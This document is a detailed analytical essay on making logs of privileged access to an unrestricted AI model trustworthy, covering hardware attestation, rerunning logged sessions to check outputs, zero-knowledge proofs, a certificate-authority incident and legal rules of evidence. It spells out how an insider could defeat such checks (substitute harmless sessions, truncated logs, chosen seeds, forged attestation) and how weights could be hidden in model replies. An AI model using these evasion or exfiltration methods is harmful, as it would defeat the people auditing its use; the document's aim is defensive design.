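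A genuine attestation report may still come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could check a legitimate server but encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. One affected system was Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. In an access log, the client is the key holder, who could send the key to the weights to a compromised server in the same way.

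### When the developer owns the machines

The engineer's post distinguishes protected execution and attestation from custody, meaning who physically holds a machine and whether anyone has tampered with it. Chip makers supply the first two. Standard attestation of an Intel machine in Google's cloud shows that the chip is real and that the firmware is the one Google published, but it includes no signature from Google confirming that the machine is in Google's building. The engineer could therefore boot the same firmware in a basement and get an identical-looking report.

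Intel has published a format, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise proposes that organisations vouch for machines as a defence against physical attacks, and Chuang and colleagues report that some systems now accept only listed processors in known locations. The reliability of such a statement depends on the signer's independence from the AI developer, which would be vouching for itself if it owned the data centre.

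The developer can improve on this by renting protected machines from a cloud company. The developer's executives then have no access to the hypervisor or the building, and any of the attacks in the table would need help from the cloud company's staff. The engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and several layers of access control at such sites, and argues that a chain of people would know about a physical attack. If the developer insists on using its own building, the outside body could keep a list of sealed machines, inspect the seals without notice, and refuse a key to any machine not on the list.

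Neither arrangement protects well against a government. A cloud company can receive a secret legal demand that it cannot tell its customer about. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are one form of such a demand. The post suggests that an agency could also compel a chip maker to hand over signing secrets, though it calls this speculative. To guard against an official who wants to use a model without a record, the machines, the log and the key shares should at least not all be within that official's jurisdiction.

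Using hardware from several independent makers would help with some of this. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) builds an append-only log by keeping a copy in each of several separate environments, so readers can compare the copies and need only one honest party. According to the post, extra copies make a record harder to falsify, because one honest copy exposes the false ones, but make a secret easier to steal, because one dishonest holder is enough. The developer can therefore spread the log over many operators, but should decrypt the weights on as few machines as it can.

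### When the developer writes the code

A matching measurement shows that the published code is running. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation does not guarantee that the code is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. The developer could publish serving software that skips the log whenever a request begins with a certain phrase, and every attestation report would still pass.

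An outsider therefore has to read the code and build it. A published binary is much less useful without its source. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source, and its build tools are proprietary. According to the engineer's post, outsiders would have to reverse engineer the binary to find out what it does.

The amount of code is also a problem. Ryan kept his device as small and simple as possible, and it only compares hashes, decrypts and signs. A serving system includes an operating system, GPU drivers and a large program for running the model. Even if the developer puts the logging step in a small module that an auditor can read in a week, the auditor would still have to check the large program, because it holds the decrypted weights and a backdoor anywhere in it could run the model without calling the module.

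The developer may release a new version of the software every week, and each version has a new hash. If the developer alone can add hashes to the approved list, the executive only needs to get a version that doesn't log approved. Requiring every version to appear in a public log leaves evidence of this, but perhaps not soon enough. Apple publishes an image within 90 days of logging its hash, or when the relevant update becomes available if that is sooner. That is a long delay for an access log, because the software could run for up to 90 days before any outsider could read it.

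The outside body could instead read each change before its key share works with the new version. It should set itself a deadline, say five working days, because a developer that waits months for approval will lobby for exceptions. Urgent security fixes are harder to handle, and Fabricked shows how badly a system can need one. The key holders could accept an urgent version for three days and withdraw their acceptance if it fails review. The executive could still exploit those three days, but there would be a public record of it.

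Each version of the serving software also needs an end date. Otherwise, the executive can start a machine with last year's version even after researchers have found a flaw in it. The key holders should refuse to give the weights key to retired versions, and the serving software should discard the key every day and request it again, so that a machine already running a retired version loses the key within a day.

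### Copies of the weights

None of this affects copies of the weights outside the protected machines, and the developer had one before it encrypted anything, because it trained the model. The executive would find it easier to run a copy on a spare machine than to forge an attestation, since running a copy takes no special equipment or knowledge of processors. Every entry in the log would still be true. The design can therefore support the claim that the log has an entry for every use of the protected machines, but not the more important claim that it has one for every use of the model.

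It is hard to prove that the other copies have been deleted. Training saves the model at intervals, and a version from a week before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished one. Staff keep copies for research, and partners may have received some. The protected machines can leak too. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft extracted a model's weights from a protected environment, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

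The developer could start the protection earlier by doing the last stage of training inside protected machines, so that the finished weights never exist unencrypted outside them. Earlier versions would still be available, and the training software would need the same outside review as the serving software. A simpler step is to encrypt every saved version under the same split key and log each decryption using Ryan's method. Researchers would find this irritating, but the executive would then have to take a copy before the rule took effect or find an engineer willing to break it.

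Running a stolen copy also takes processors, so a copy that ran for weeks could still show up on the cloud company's bill. But an executive who wants the model for one afternoon could borrow a machine that engineers already use for other work, and the bill would look the same as usual.

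## Recomputing a logged session to check the model and its output

An auditor who has a copy of the model's weights can test a transcript without trusting the machine that produced it. The auditor gives the logged prompt to the model named in the entry and checks whether that model would have returned the logged output. This works even months after the session, as long as the custodian still has the hashed transcript and the developer has kept that exact version of the model. The test can reveal that the named model did not write the logged output, but not whether the session in the transcript is the one that took place.

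### Why two identical runs can differ

Rerunning a logged prompt and comparing the two texts would wrongly flag honest developers, because a model can give different outputs to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one prompt to the same large model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. They used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the differences did not come from random sampling.

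Differences between the logged and recomputed results come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and stores 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it stores as 101. Graphics processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add numbers depends partly on how many other users' requests they are handling.

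Such a tiny change usually has no effect. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the two texts may have little in common after that.

He's experiment also suggests a remedy, because much of the variation disappears if the software always adds numbers in the same order and the model and hardware stay the same. A developer could run its privileged sessions this way, and an auditor with the same setup could then check that the recomputed outputs match the logged ones exactly. Where sessions run on a mixture of machines and software, the auditor needs a test that tolerates small differences.

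### Fixing the random numbers

Chat models seldom use greedy decoding. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software adds some randomness before choosing. It calculates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. If the log records the seed, the auditor can repeat the random part of every choice exactly, and only rounding can still make the results differ.

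In a common method, the software calculates a total for each token:

total = logit + T × random number for that token

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. The software picks the token with the highest total. In the test that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, the auditor recalculates the totals and scores the token in the log:

score = highest total − total of the logged token

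Suppose the executive in the invented case asks for the plan with T set to 1, and the model is about to choose the first word of its reply. The numbers are made up.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the log holds this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Here | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Sorry | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 7.2 |

An accurate log contains "First". If the totals for "First" and "Here" had been almost equal, an accurate log might have contained either, and the score would have been close to zero either way. If someone has replaced the reply with an invented refusal beginning with "Sorry", the score is 7.2, which is far too large for rounding to explain.

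The auditor caps very large scores so that one odd token can't dominate the average, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with that of runs known to be honest. The auditor feeds the whole transcript to the model and gets the logits for every position in one pass, without generating a new reply, so a difference at one token doesn't affect the comparison at the next. This is typically three to five times as fast per token as generating text.

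Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between the provider and the verifier, and where they could differ, there were usually only two or three candidates. The test detected a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting a subtler change to the precision of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000.

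Detection was hardest when the definition of "honest" included several kinds of hardware. Under that definition, the averaged score for the 30-billion-parameter model failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. It did detect the change when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, so an auditor should ask the developer to record which machines served each session. The tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft the text. They also didn't include models as large as those a leading developer would restrict.

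### A separate server for reruns

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a model and wants to steal its weights. Sending the weights out directly would attract attention, so the attacker hides them in ordinary replies. A model could word most answers in many ways, so the attacker can encode data in the choice of words. Once the seed fixes nearly every word, the attacker has almost no room left to hide data.

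In their system, the gateway logs every prompt, output and seed, along with the model release and code version. An isolated verification server reruns a random selection of the prompts using a trusted copy of the model. The security team investigates any large differences from the logged outputs.

The paper measures what an attacker could still hide by counting the tokens the check would accept at each position. An attacker can send one bit where the check accepts two tokens, and nothing where it accepts only one. With 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens, the check on a 30-billion-parameter model left an attacker less than 0.5% of the information the text could otherwise have carried. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, and its introduction gives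 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. A developer would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

For an access log, the isolated server is as useful as the scoring. If an outside body kept the unrestricted model's weights in its own office, there would be one more copy to steal. The developer could instead keep the verification server in its own building, while the outside body controlled the software and chose which entries to check. The server needs to send out only a verdict on each entry, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting its outgoing traffic so severely that nobody could steal the model through it.

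The auditor should choose entries to recompute at random, and only after the developer has deposited them, as with the transcripts it reads. The server also needs protection from the people it checks, because if the executive's administrators can change its software, they can make it approve everything.

### What a rerun exposes in an access log

Suppose the executive writes the invented transcript of three declined election questions by hand, names the unrestricted model and makes up a seed. The rerun shows that this model would almost certainly have answered, and the refusals get high scores from the first word. Having a different model write the refusals wouldn't help the executive, because their words still wouldn't follow from the seed. The conversation is about 900 tokens long, which is more than the 100 to 500 that the tests needed to detect a wrong seed.

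Recomputing the session also exposes a log in which only the question was changed. Each token depends on everything before it, so the model's real answer about a particular election authority would fit badly after a question about postal voting. This helps with the prompts, because the recorders in the Hearsay study could not confirm that a user had written them.

If someone edited only a few sentences of a real reply, the average score over the whole session might barely change, so the edit is harder to detect that way. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens from the 30-billion-parameter model got the most suspicious score possible. A genuine session of 60,000 tokens would contain about 60 such tokens, scattered through the text. Finding 30 of them in two neighbouring sentences would be a good reason to investigate.

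A false model name is easy to detect if the models are very different. It may be harder if the entry names the public version and the session used the unrestricted one, because the two could agree on most tokens of an ordinary answer. They would differ most where the public version would have refused, which is also where an auditor most needs to tell them apart. The four misconfigurations in the main DiFR tests did not include two versions of a model that differ only in their refusals, so a developer would have to test that case itself.

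### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

A slightly altered model chooses the same token most of the time, so comparing tokens is a weak test. Karvonen and colleagues also compare activations, the numbers a model calculates internally to produce each token. There are thousands of these for every token, too many to store, so the serving system compresses them into a fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers. It does this by multiplying them by a random matrix that the auditor can reproduce. The auditor computes a fingerprint the same way during the rerun and measures the distance between the two.

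This method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. It could detect the subtler change to working memory with less than half a byte of storage per token when the provider and verifier used the same hardware. When their hardware differed, reaching the same accuracy on the 30-billion-parameter model took up to 30 bytes per token. Unlike the token test, Activation-DiFR requires the serving system to calculate and save extra data during the session.

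Fingerprints show that somebody passed the text through the model, but not that the model wrote it. The executive could run the handwritten refusals through the unrestricted model as if it had written them, save the resulting fingerprints, and pass this check. The seed test would still catch this. An auditor should use fingerprints only alongside the seed test, mainly to settle which model ran when a session is too short to tell from the tokens.

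### When the auditor can't have the weights

A developer may refuse to give an outsider's software any access to the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit designed for this situation. The audit is meant to detect when a commercial AI service secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it sells to customers.

The provider first publishes a hash of its model. For each request, it records the logits used to generate the reply, then sends the customer the reply with a commitment to that record. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, gets a reply, then reveals itself and demands proof that the recorded logits are close to those of a high-precision run of the model matching the published hash. Because the provider has already committed to its record, it can't change the record to suit the audit.

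Keeping these records slowed the service by about 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so the method depends on auditing very few requests. With an estimated false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, auditing a single request detected the use of a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time, but detected a lower-precision number format only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time.

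Such low rates are good enough against a provider that cheats regularly. If it cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit has a 1% chance of exposing the cheating when it examines one of them, 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰). Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests, because cheating less often would save it little money. That reasoning doesn't apply to the executive, who has no interest in saving money and may need only one session.

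The auditor in this design also knows what it asked and what it received because it took part in the conversation, whereas nobody from the outside body took part in the session logged under Rivera's name. The outside body could still use the method in its own test sessions to confirm that the "unrestricted version" in the log is always the same model. According to the paper's abstract, the audit needs no trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its proofs inside Intel's TDX environment, for which other researchers have forged reports.

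### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation with secret inputs gave a certain result, without revealing those inputs. The developer could use one to prove that its secret weights produced the logged output from the logged prompt. The auditor would not have to trust a chip maker or hold a copy of the model.

The difficulty is that proving a model's output takes a long time. In a 2025 review by Karvonen and colleagues, one system took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another needed 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. They cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

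*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports needing much less computation. Older systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, which can give a different answer from the model that ran. Song's system records the real calculation as it happens and afterwards proves a random sample of its pieces. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds to produce on one graphics processor and about 10 milliseconds to check on an ordinary processor. These are the developer's own measurements, on a model more than a hundred times smaller than the largest that Guo and colleagues used. Song also says that the argument that this faster version keeps the weights secret is unfinished.

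With the default settings, the proof would still pass if a provider replaced just under half of the tokens in every reply. Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model for whole replies, but someone falsifying an access log might only need to replace a few paragraphs. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, but several paragraphs of a long reply could still be false.

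A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the provider ran the model a customer thinks they are paying for. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that the proof ties the output to the secret weights the provider committed to, but not to how much computing the provider did, so a provider could sell a small model as a large one. This doesn't affect an auditor who can examine the weights, but one who relies on proofs alone needs other evidence that the committed file is the unrestricted model.

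### A harmless session in place of the real one

Song says the proof concerns "possession of a compliant trace", meaning a record of a calculation that follows the rules. It doesn't show which machine did the calculation, or when. Producing such a record afterwards costs at least as much as running the model honestly, so a provider can't save money that way, but the executive would be willing to pay for a second session.

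Suppose the executive spends two hours on the plan in Rivera's session. The executive then opens a new session with the same unrestricted model, asks the three questions from the standard refusal test, and has the logging software submit that transcript in place of the first. The prompts, outputs, seed and model name are all genuine. When the auditor reruns the submitted session, nearly every token matches and the remaining differences are normal. The fingerprints also match, and the developer could supply a valid zero-knowledge proof.

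Recomputing a session can't expose a false log entry if the model really did produce the logged answers to the logged questions. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their setting, where a log could contain outputs that the model would have generated while the server sent out something else. Their system therefore assumes that the log is correct when written.

| What the executive puts in the log | Result of the rerun |
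|---|---|
| A conversation written by hand | Fails |
| The model's real answers after different questions | Fails |
| The real session with the wrong model name | Fails where the two models would have answered differently |
| Only the first 3 of the session's 41 exchanges | Passes |
| The most innocent of several attempts at the same question | Passes |
| A harmless session with the same model | Passes |
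| The real session under Rivera's name with a false purpose | Passes |

The shortened session passes recomputation because each answer depends only on what came before it. If the executive began with the three test questions, those exchanges are the same whether or not 38 more followed. The processor-time records could still contradict both the shortened session and a brief substitute, as long as the executive can't edit those records.

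The row about several attempts depends on who chooses the seed. Rinberg and colleagues warn that someone who can pick seeds, or keep restarting until the model gives the answer they want, can manipulate outputs in ways a rerun can't detect. To prevent this, the outside body could calculate each seed from a secret key and the hash of the prompt, and log every request. Repeating a prompt would then produce the same seed, and each rewording would be logged. But the executive could run the real session with their own seed and request an official one only for the substitute session. To prevent that, the serving system would have to refuse any seed the outside body had not issued, so the auditor would still need proof of what the serving system runs.

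The substitution is also a little harder if the system submits the transcript's hash within a minute of the end of a session, because the executive then has to prepare the harmless session in advance or get the software to delay the entry. Preparing one takes a few minutes, so the deadline would mainly stop an executive who hadn't thought about the log until after the session.

### How many sessions to rerun

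Suppose the auditor reruns a share p of all entries, chosen at random, and the log contains k false entries of a kind that a rerun exposes. The auditor misses any one of them with probability 1 − p, and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of entries rerun | 1 false entry | 10 false entries | 100 false entries | 300 false entries |
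|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rerunning a small random sample of messages works well against anyone who has to cheat many times. Someone stealing a model's weights through its replies has to, because the weights would fill an enormous number of messages. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages carry stolen data, about 460 random reruns have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of including at least 100, the auditor needs 12,460 reruns. They compare random checking to a prison in which inmates behave because they never know when the guard is watching, but note that the comparison holds only if the thief can't take everything in one go.

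If only one entry is false, the formula reduces to p, so rerunning a small sample of sessions is as unlikely to find the executive's session as opening a small sample of transcripts. The threat of being caught later may also fail to deter the executive if the plan would give them power over the people who would punish them.

The auditor can deal with this by rerunning every session. If each of the 50,000 entries a year recorded a session as long as the executive's 60,000 tokens, the total would be 3 billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so at $3 per million the whole year would cost about $9,000. Even if the unrestricted model cost ten times as much to run, a developer could easily afford it.

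But the formula applies only to false entries that a rerun would expose. If a rerun exposes a given kind of false entry with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − p × d)ᵏ, which has the same form as the calculation by Guo and colleagues. For a handwritten conversation of several hundred tokens, d is close to 1, and rerunning every entry makes detection nearly certain. For a harmless session that really ran on the named model, d is no higher than the false alarm rate, which is close to zero, so rerunning all 50,000 entries would not help find the executive's session.

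## What a false entry that cannot be changed is still good for

Suppose the executive's false entry gets past every check. It names Rivera, cites ticket 4471, describes a test of refusals, and stays in the log permanently. The executive cannot change it later either, and that is the best reason to keep such a log even though some of its entries are false.

### A story the liar can't revise

Someone who has to lie about the past does best to wait until they know which files the investigators have and which colleagues have talked, because they can then give an account that fits that evidence. An editable database lets them put that account on record. If the plan leaks, the executive can change the recorded purpose to "authorised exercise on threats to elections" and add a backdated approval from a manager. Anyone who compares the leaked plan with the record will then find that they agree.

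With an append-only log, the executive has to give an account on the day of the session, before knowing what will become public, and that account is signed with the developer's key. The executive can add a correction later, but the auditor can see roughly when it was added, and a correction filed the day after a journalist calls won't convince many people.

The false entry is also easier to prove than a plot. It is hard to show what the executive meant to do with the plan, but investigators need only the entry and an authentic transcript to show that a session logged as a refusal test was something else.

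The log doesn't make a transcript any more likely to surface, though. Let p be the chance that evidence of the session comes out, q the chance that investigators who have it can make a case against the executive, and w the chance that the plan succeeds and puts the executive beyond punishment. If these are independent, the chance of punishment is

(1 − w) × p × q

The log can raise only q. Suppose p is 20% and w is 0. If an editable database leaves q at 25%, the chance of punishment is 5%. If the log raises q to 75%, the chance is 15%. If the plan has an even chance of success, both figures halve. These numbers are invented for illustration. A researcher who uses the unrestricted model to help a friend's business gains little and could lose a career, so a 15% risk may well be enough to deter them. The same risk is a much weaker threat to someone who expects to be running the country.

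### Eight months later

Suppose an engineer who looked after the developer's backups leaves the company and gives the outside body a copy of a session file containing all 41 requests and the plan. The auditor finds the entry for that session and checks its inclusion proof against the tree head saved eight months earlier. Because the proof matches, the developer can't claim that the entry used to be different.

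The auditor gets the salt from the custodian, hashes it together with the leaked file, and compares the result with the hash in the entry. If they match, the developer committed to this exact file eight months ago, so nobody can plausibly call it a forgery, and the summary is false. The copy must be identical to the original, so a genuine transcript would fail the test if the engineer had removed a colleague's name or saved the file in another format.

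If the hashes differ, either the leaked file was altered or forged, or the executive committed to something else. The auditor can then ask the developer for the file that matches. If the developer produces an ordinary conversation about refusals, the auditor has two conflicting transcripts of the same session and may be able to tell which is real from the gateway's counts for that day.

| What the executive might say | With an editable database | With the append-only log |
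|---|---|---|
| "It was an authorised exercise" | The executive can rewrite the entry to agree | The entry filed at the time describes a refusal test |
| "The transcript is a forgery" | The executive can replace the hash | Fails if the file matches the logged hash |
| "The entry was a clerical error" | Not needed | Possible, but the purpose and the summary would both have to be wrong by accident |
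| "Rivera did it" | Possible | Possible, and the entry supports it |

The last row is the most troubling, because a false entry that nobody can change is also lasting evidence against the person it names. The entry names Rivera and not the executive, so she could end up like the subpostmasters in the Horizon case, having to disprove a record that carries her ID. Her best protection is a signed denial in the same log, filed when she first received notice of the session. The denial would predate the leak by eight months, so nobody could accuse her of inventing it to fit the transcript.

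### What has to hold

The executive has reason to fear the entry only under certain conditions.

- The signature has to lead to a person. The developer's key signs every entry, so a contradiction proves only that the company filed something false, and the company can blame its software. If a named officer signs for each batch of entries, someone has to explain the contradiction.
- The evidence has to last. If the developer deletes its gateway and login records after 90 days, they are gone when the transcript surfaces, and the auditor can't find out who was at the keyboard.
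- Someone has to be able and willing to impose a penalty. A board that owes its seats to the executive may accept the clerical error.
- The entry has to be specific. "Research on elections" would fit both the refusal test and the plan, so no transcript could contradict it.
- Each session can have only one entry. Otherwise the executive could file one that calls the session a refusal test and another that calls it an authorised exercise, and later point to whichever fits the evidence. Session numbers issued by the gateway would expose the duplicate.

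### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Outsiders have used certificate logs to hold an organisation to what it had signed. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Anyone who had one of the private keys and could intercept a user's traffic could have posed as the service to any device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not.

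*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), sent to Mozilla's public security list on 3 September 2025, gave the serial numbers of three of these certificates that were still valid. By the next day Cloudflare had published all twelve, with the times Fina issued and revoked each one. The certificates named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and mostly unregistered domains such as test1.hr, which indicated that nobody had checked who controlled the domains.

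Fina then had to explain a record it could not edit. Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, wrote on Fina's behalf that staff had made the certificates for internal tests and had entered the address by mistake. That may be true, but a single typing error doesn't explain twelve certificates over eighteen months. Fina's published rules had also allowed test certificates from its live system since June 2019, so an observer could see that the problem went beyond a typing error.

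The public record also made it hard for Fina to limit what it admitted. Its first report covered only 1.1.1.1. An outsider replied that Fina had also issued a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address, and had revoked it that same morning without mentioning it. Other people searched public certificate records and found Fina certificates for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Fina's full report counted 13 certificates, the twelve for 1.1.1.1 and the one for Oracle's address. When a reader asked why it left out the other kinds, Perincic answered that Fina had started with the most important cases and was now examining the rest.

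The log proved what Fina had signed, but it could not establish what had happened to the private keys. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this. It looked for signs that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 across the internet and found none, but it cannot see interception close to a user. The claim that nobody misused the certificates therefore still depends largely on Fina's word.

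Finding the certificates also took far too long. They had been in public view for up to eighteen months, even though Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. The alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, Cloudflare had too many notices to review by hand, and it had not switched alerts on for all its domains. Its staff also mishandled two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare called the detection lucky, because most software that connects to the kind of service these certificates covered doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out. Perincic acknowledged that Fina had left 33 valid certificates of another type out of the public logs.

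The consequences were moderate. Microsoft blocked the certificates on the evening of 3 September, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning. The Croatian supervisor required an audit by an outside firm that had never audited Fina before, and the firm delivered its report in February 2026. Fina rewrote its rules, trained its staff, and installed software to check certificates for errors, which it had lacked. In 2026, Fina's *Legislation, Documents and Conformance Certificates* still presents the agency as a qualified provider under EU law.

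Entrust, a much better-known authority than Fina, faced a harsher penalty. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla, doubting Entrust's compliance, decided to stop trusting certificates it issued after November 2024. They could not do the same to Fina, since they had never trusted it. The penalty for a false entry depends on who relies on the submitter, and an AI developer would have only one or two outside bodies relying on it.

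Fina's case was also easier than the Rivera case would be, because the logged certificate was itself what Fina should not have made, and Zhang only had to read it. To show that the Rivera entry is false, somebody would have to produce the transcript.

### What a court would make of the entry

A hash helps show that a record is what the person presenting it claims it is, but American courts decide separately whether they may rely on its contents.

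A Merkle log suits Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence well. Under Rule 902(13), as U.S. Courts publishes it, a record from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result" needs no witness to authenticate it if a qualified person certifies the process. LexBlog gives the example of a dispute over a USB device, where the expert's certificate would explain how the operating system records that someone connected a storage device, why that method is accurate, and how the printout reflects the system's data. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, which experts ordinarily authenticate by comparing hash values.

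The phrase "accurate result" could mislead a reader here, because the expert in the Rivera case could honestly certify that the log accurately stores whatever the developer submits, even if it is false. Under the rule's committee note, a certificate for a spreadsheet likewise establishes only that the spreadsheet came from the computer, and the other side may still object that its information is unreliable.

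The second question brings in the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts generally exclude it. An automatic timestamp is usually not hearsay because no person stated it, but "Safety evaluation", typed by the executive, is a person's statement. *§ 33.10 BUSINESS RECORDS*, a textbook chapter, lists the conditions for an important exception, business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its information, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept it in the course of its regular activity, as a regular practice, and a custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate must show all this.

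Even then, the court can exclude the record if its source or preparation suggests it is untrustworthy. In the Colorado Judicial Branch's published wording, the opponent has to show this. Richter, who proposes extending the same safeguard to other kinds of hearsay, describes the result as presumptive admission with a chance for the opponent to object.

How a court would treat the Rivera entry therefore depends on who presents it and why. If the election authority sued the developer, the developer might offer the entry to prove that a safety evaluation took place, arguing that it is a routine business record filed within a minute of the session. The authority would answer with the leaked transcript. But the authority could also offer the entry to prove that the developer filed a false account. The hearsay rule would not apply then, because the authority would not be asking the court to believe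 the entry. The entry could also be admitted against the developer as the statement of an opposing party, a ground that Indiana University's teaching notes list for official records.

The Colorado Judicial Branch text also lets a party use the absence of a record to show that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such events and the opponent does not show that the source is untrustworthy. An executive who kept a session out of the log could therefore cite the log as evidence that the session never happened. The other side would need something like a gap in the gateway's numbering to rebut this.

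### What current rules demand of the writer

Few rules for AI logs deal directly with false entries. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events, but it sets no general standard for whether an entry is true. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometrics, it also lists the minimum the logs must contain, including who verified each result. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duty until late 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until eight months later for AI in the regulated products in Annex I. An unrestricted model that staff use inside a laboratory may fall into neither group.

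Two other parts of the act matter more to the deterrence argument. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. A company that kept them for only six months would have deleted them before the transcript surfaced at eight months. Article 99 allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If a regulator asked for the Rivera entry, the developer could face that fine for supplying it.

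Zhao reports that the international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026 and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao had access to neither text. The publicly available drafts emphasize integrity more than truth. One of them, the internet standards body's draft on AI agent identity, known as AIMS, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. Zhao proposes that such guidance also name a second writer, such as a gateway, for every class of consequential action, and require the two records to be compared routinely.

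California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to punishing a lie. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. It also prohibits the largest developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Rivera entry mentions no catastrophic risk, so it would probably not break this law by itself. But if the developer's framework promised accurate logs of privileged access, a later declaration that the developer had kept that promise might break it. The act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company deceived by its own executive would have a defence.

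The executive would have more to fear from an older federal obstruction law that is not about AI. It sets a prison term of up to 20 years for knowingly making a false entry in any record with intent to impede a federal investigation or other federal matter. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent from other evidence, but the append-only log would help them show what the entry said and the latest date it could have been written.

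### Whether a "verified" mark does harm

Critics can reply that such logs make matters worse, because a "verified" mark beside a false entry leads people to believe it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by showing auditors the same false entries with and without the mark and counting how many they accept. Indirect evidence comes from the Hearsay experiments, where readers overstated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. Zhao also lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about AI agents, and advises buyers who hear it to ask which record the agent does not write.

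Fina had annual internal and external audits and a place on the EU's list of trusted providers, but its rules allowed improper test certificates for more than six years. When a reader asked which audit might have caught this, Perincic named those annual audits. Unmitigated Risk notes that one of Fina's issuing services had only about 201 unexpired certificates, yet Microsoft's trust in it left Windows users exposed. Few people looked, perhaps partly because they had reason to believe that somebody was checking.

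In the example, the log tripled q, the chance of making a case once evidence surfaces. Under the deterrence formula, it would therefore do net harm only if false confidence cut p, the chance that evidence surfaces at all, by more than two-thirds, from 20% to below about 7%. That seems unlikely if most evidence comes from leaks and witnesses, because a database entry marked as verified probably wouldn't stop an engineer with a copy of the plan from speaking up. But it is quite possible if most evidence comes from audits, since a regulator short of money might decide that verified entries don't need auditing.

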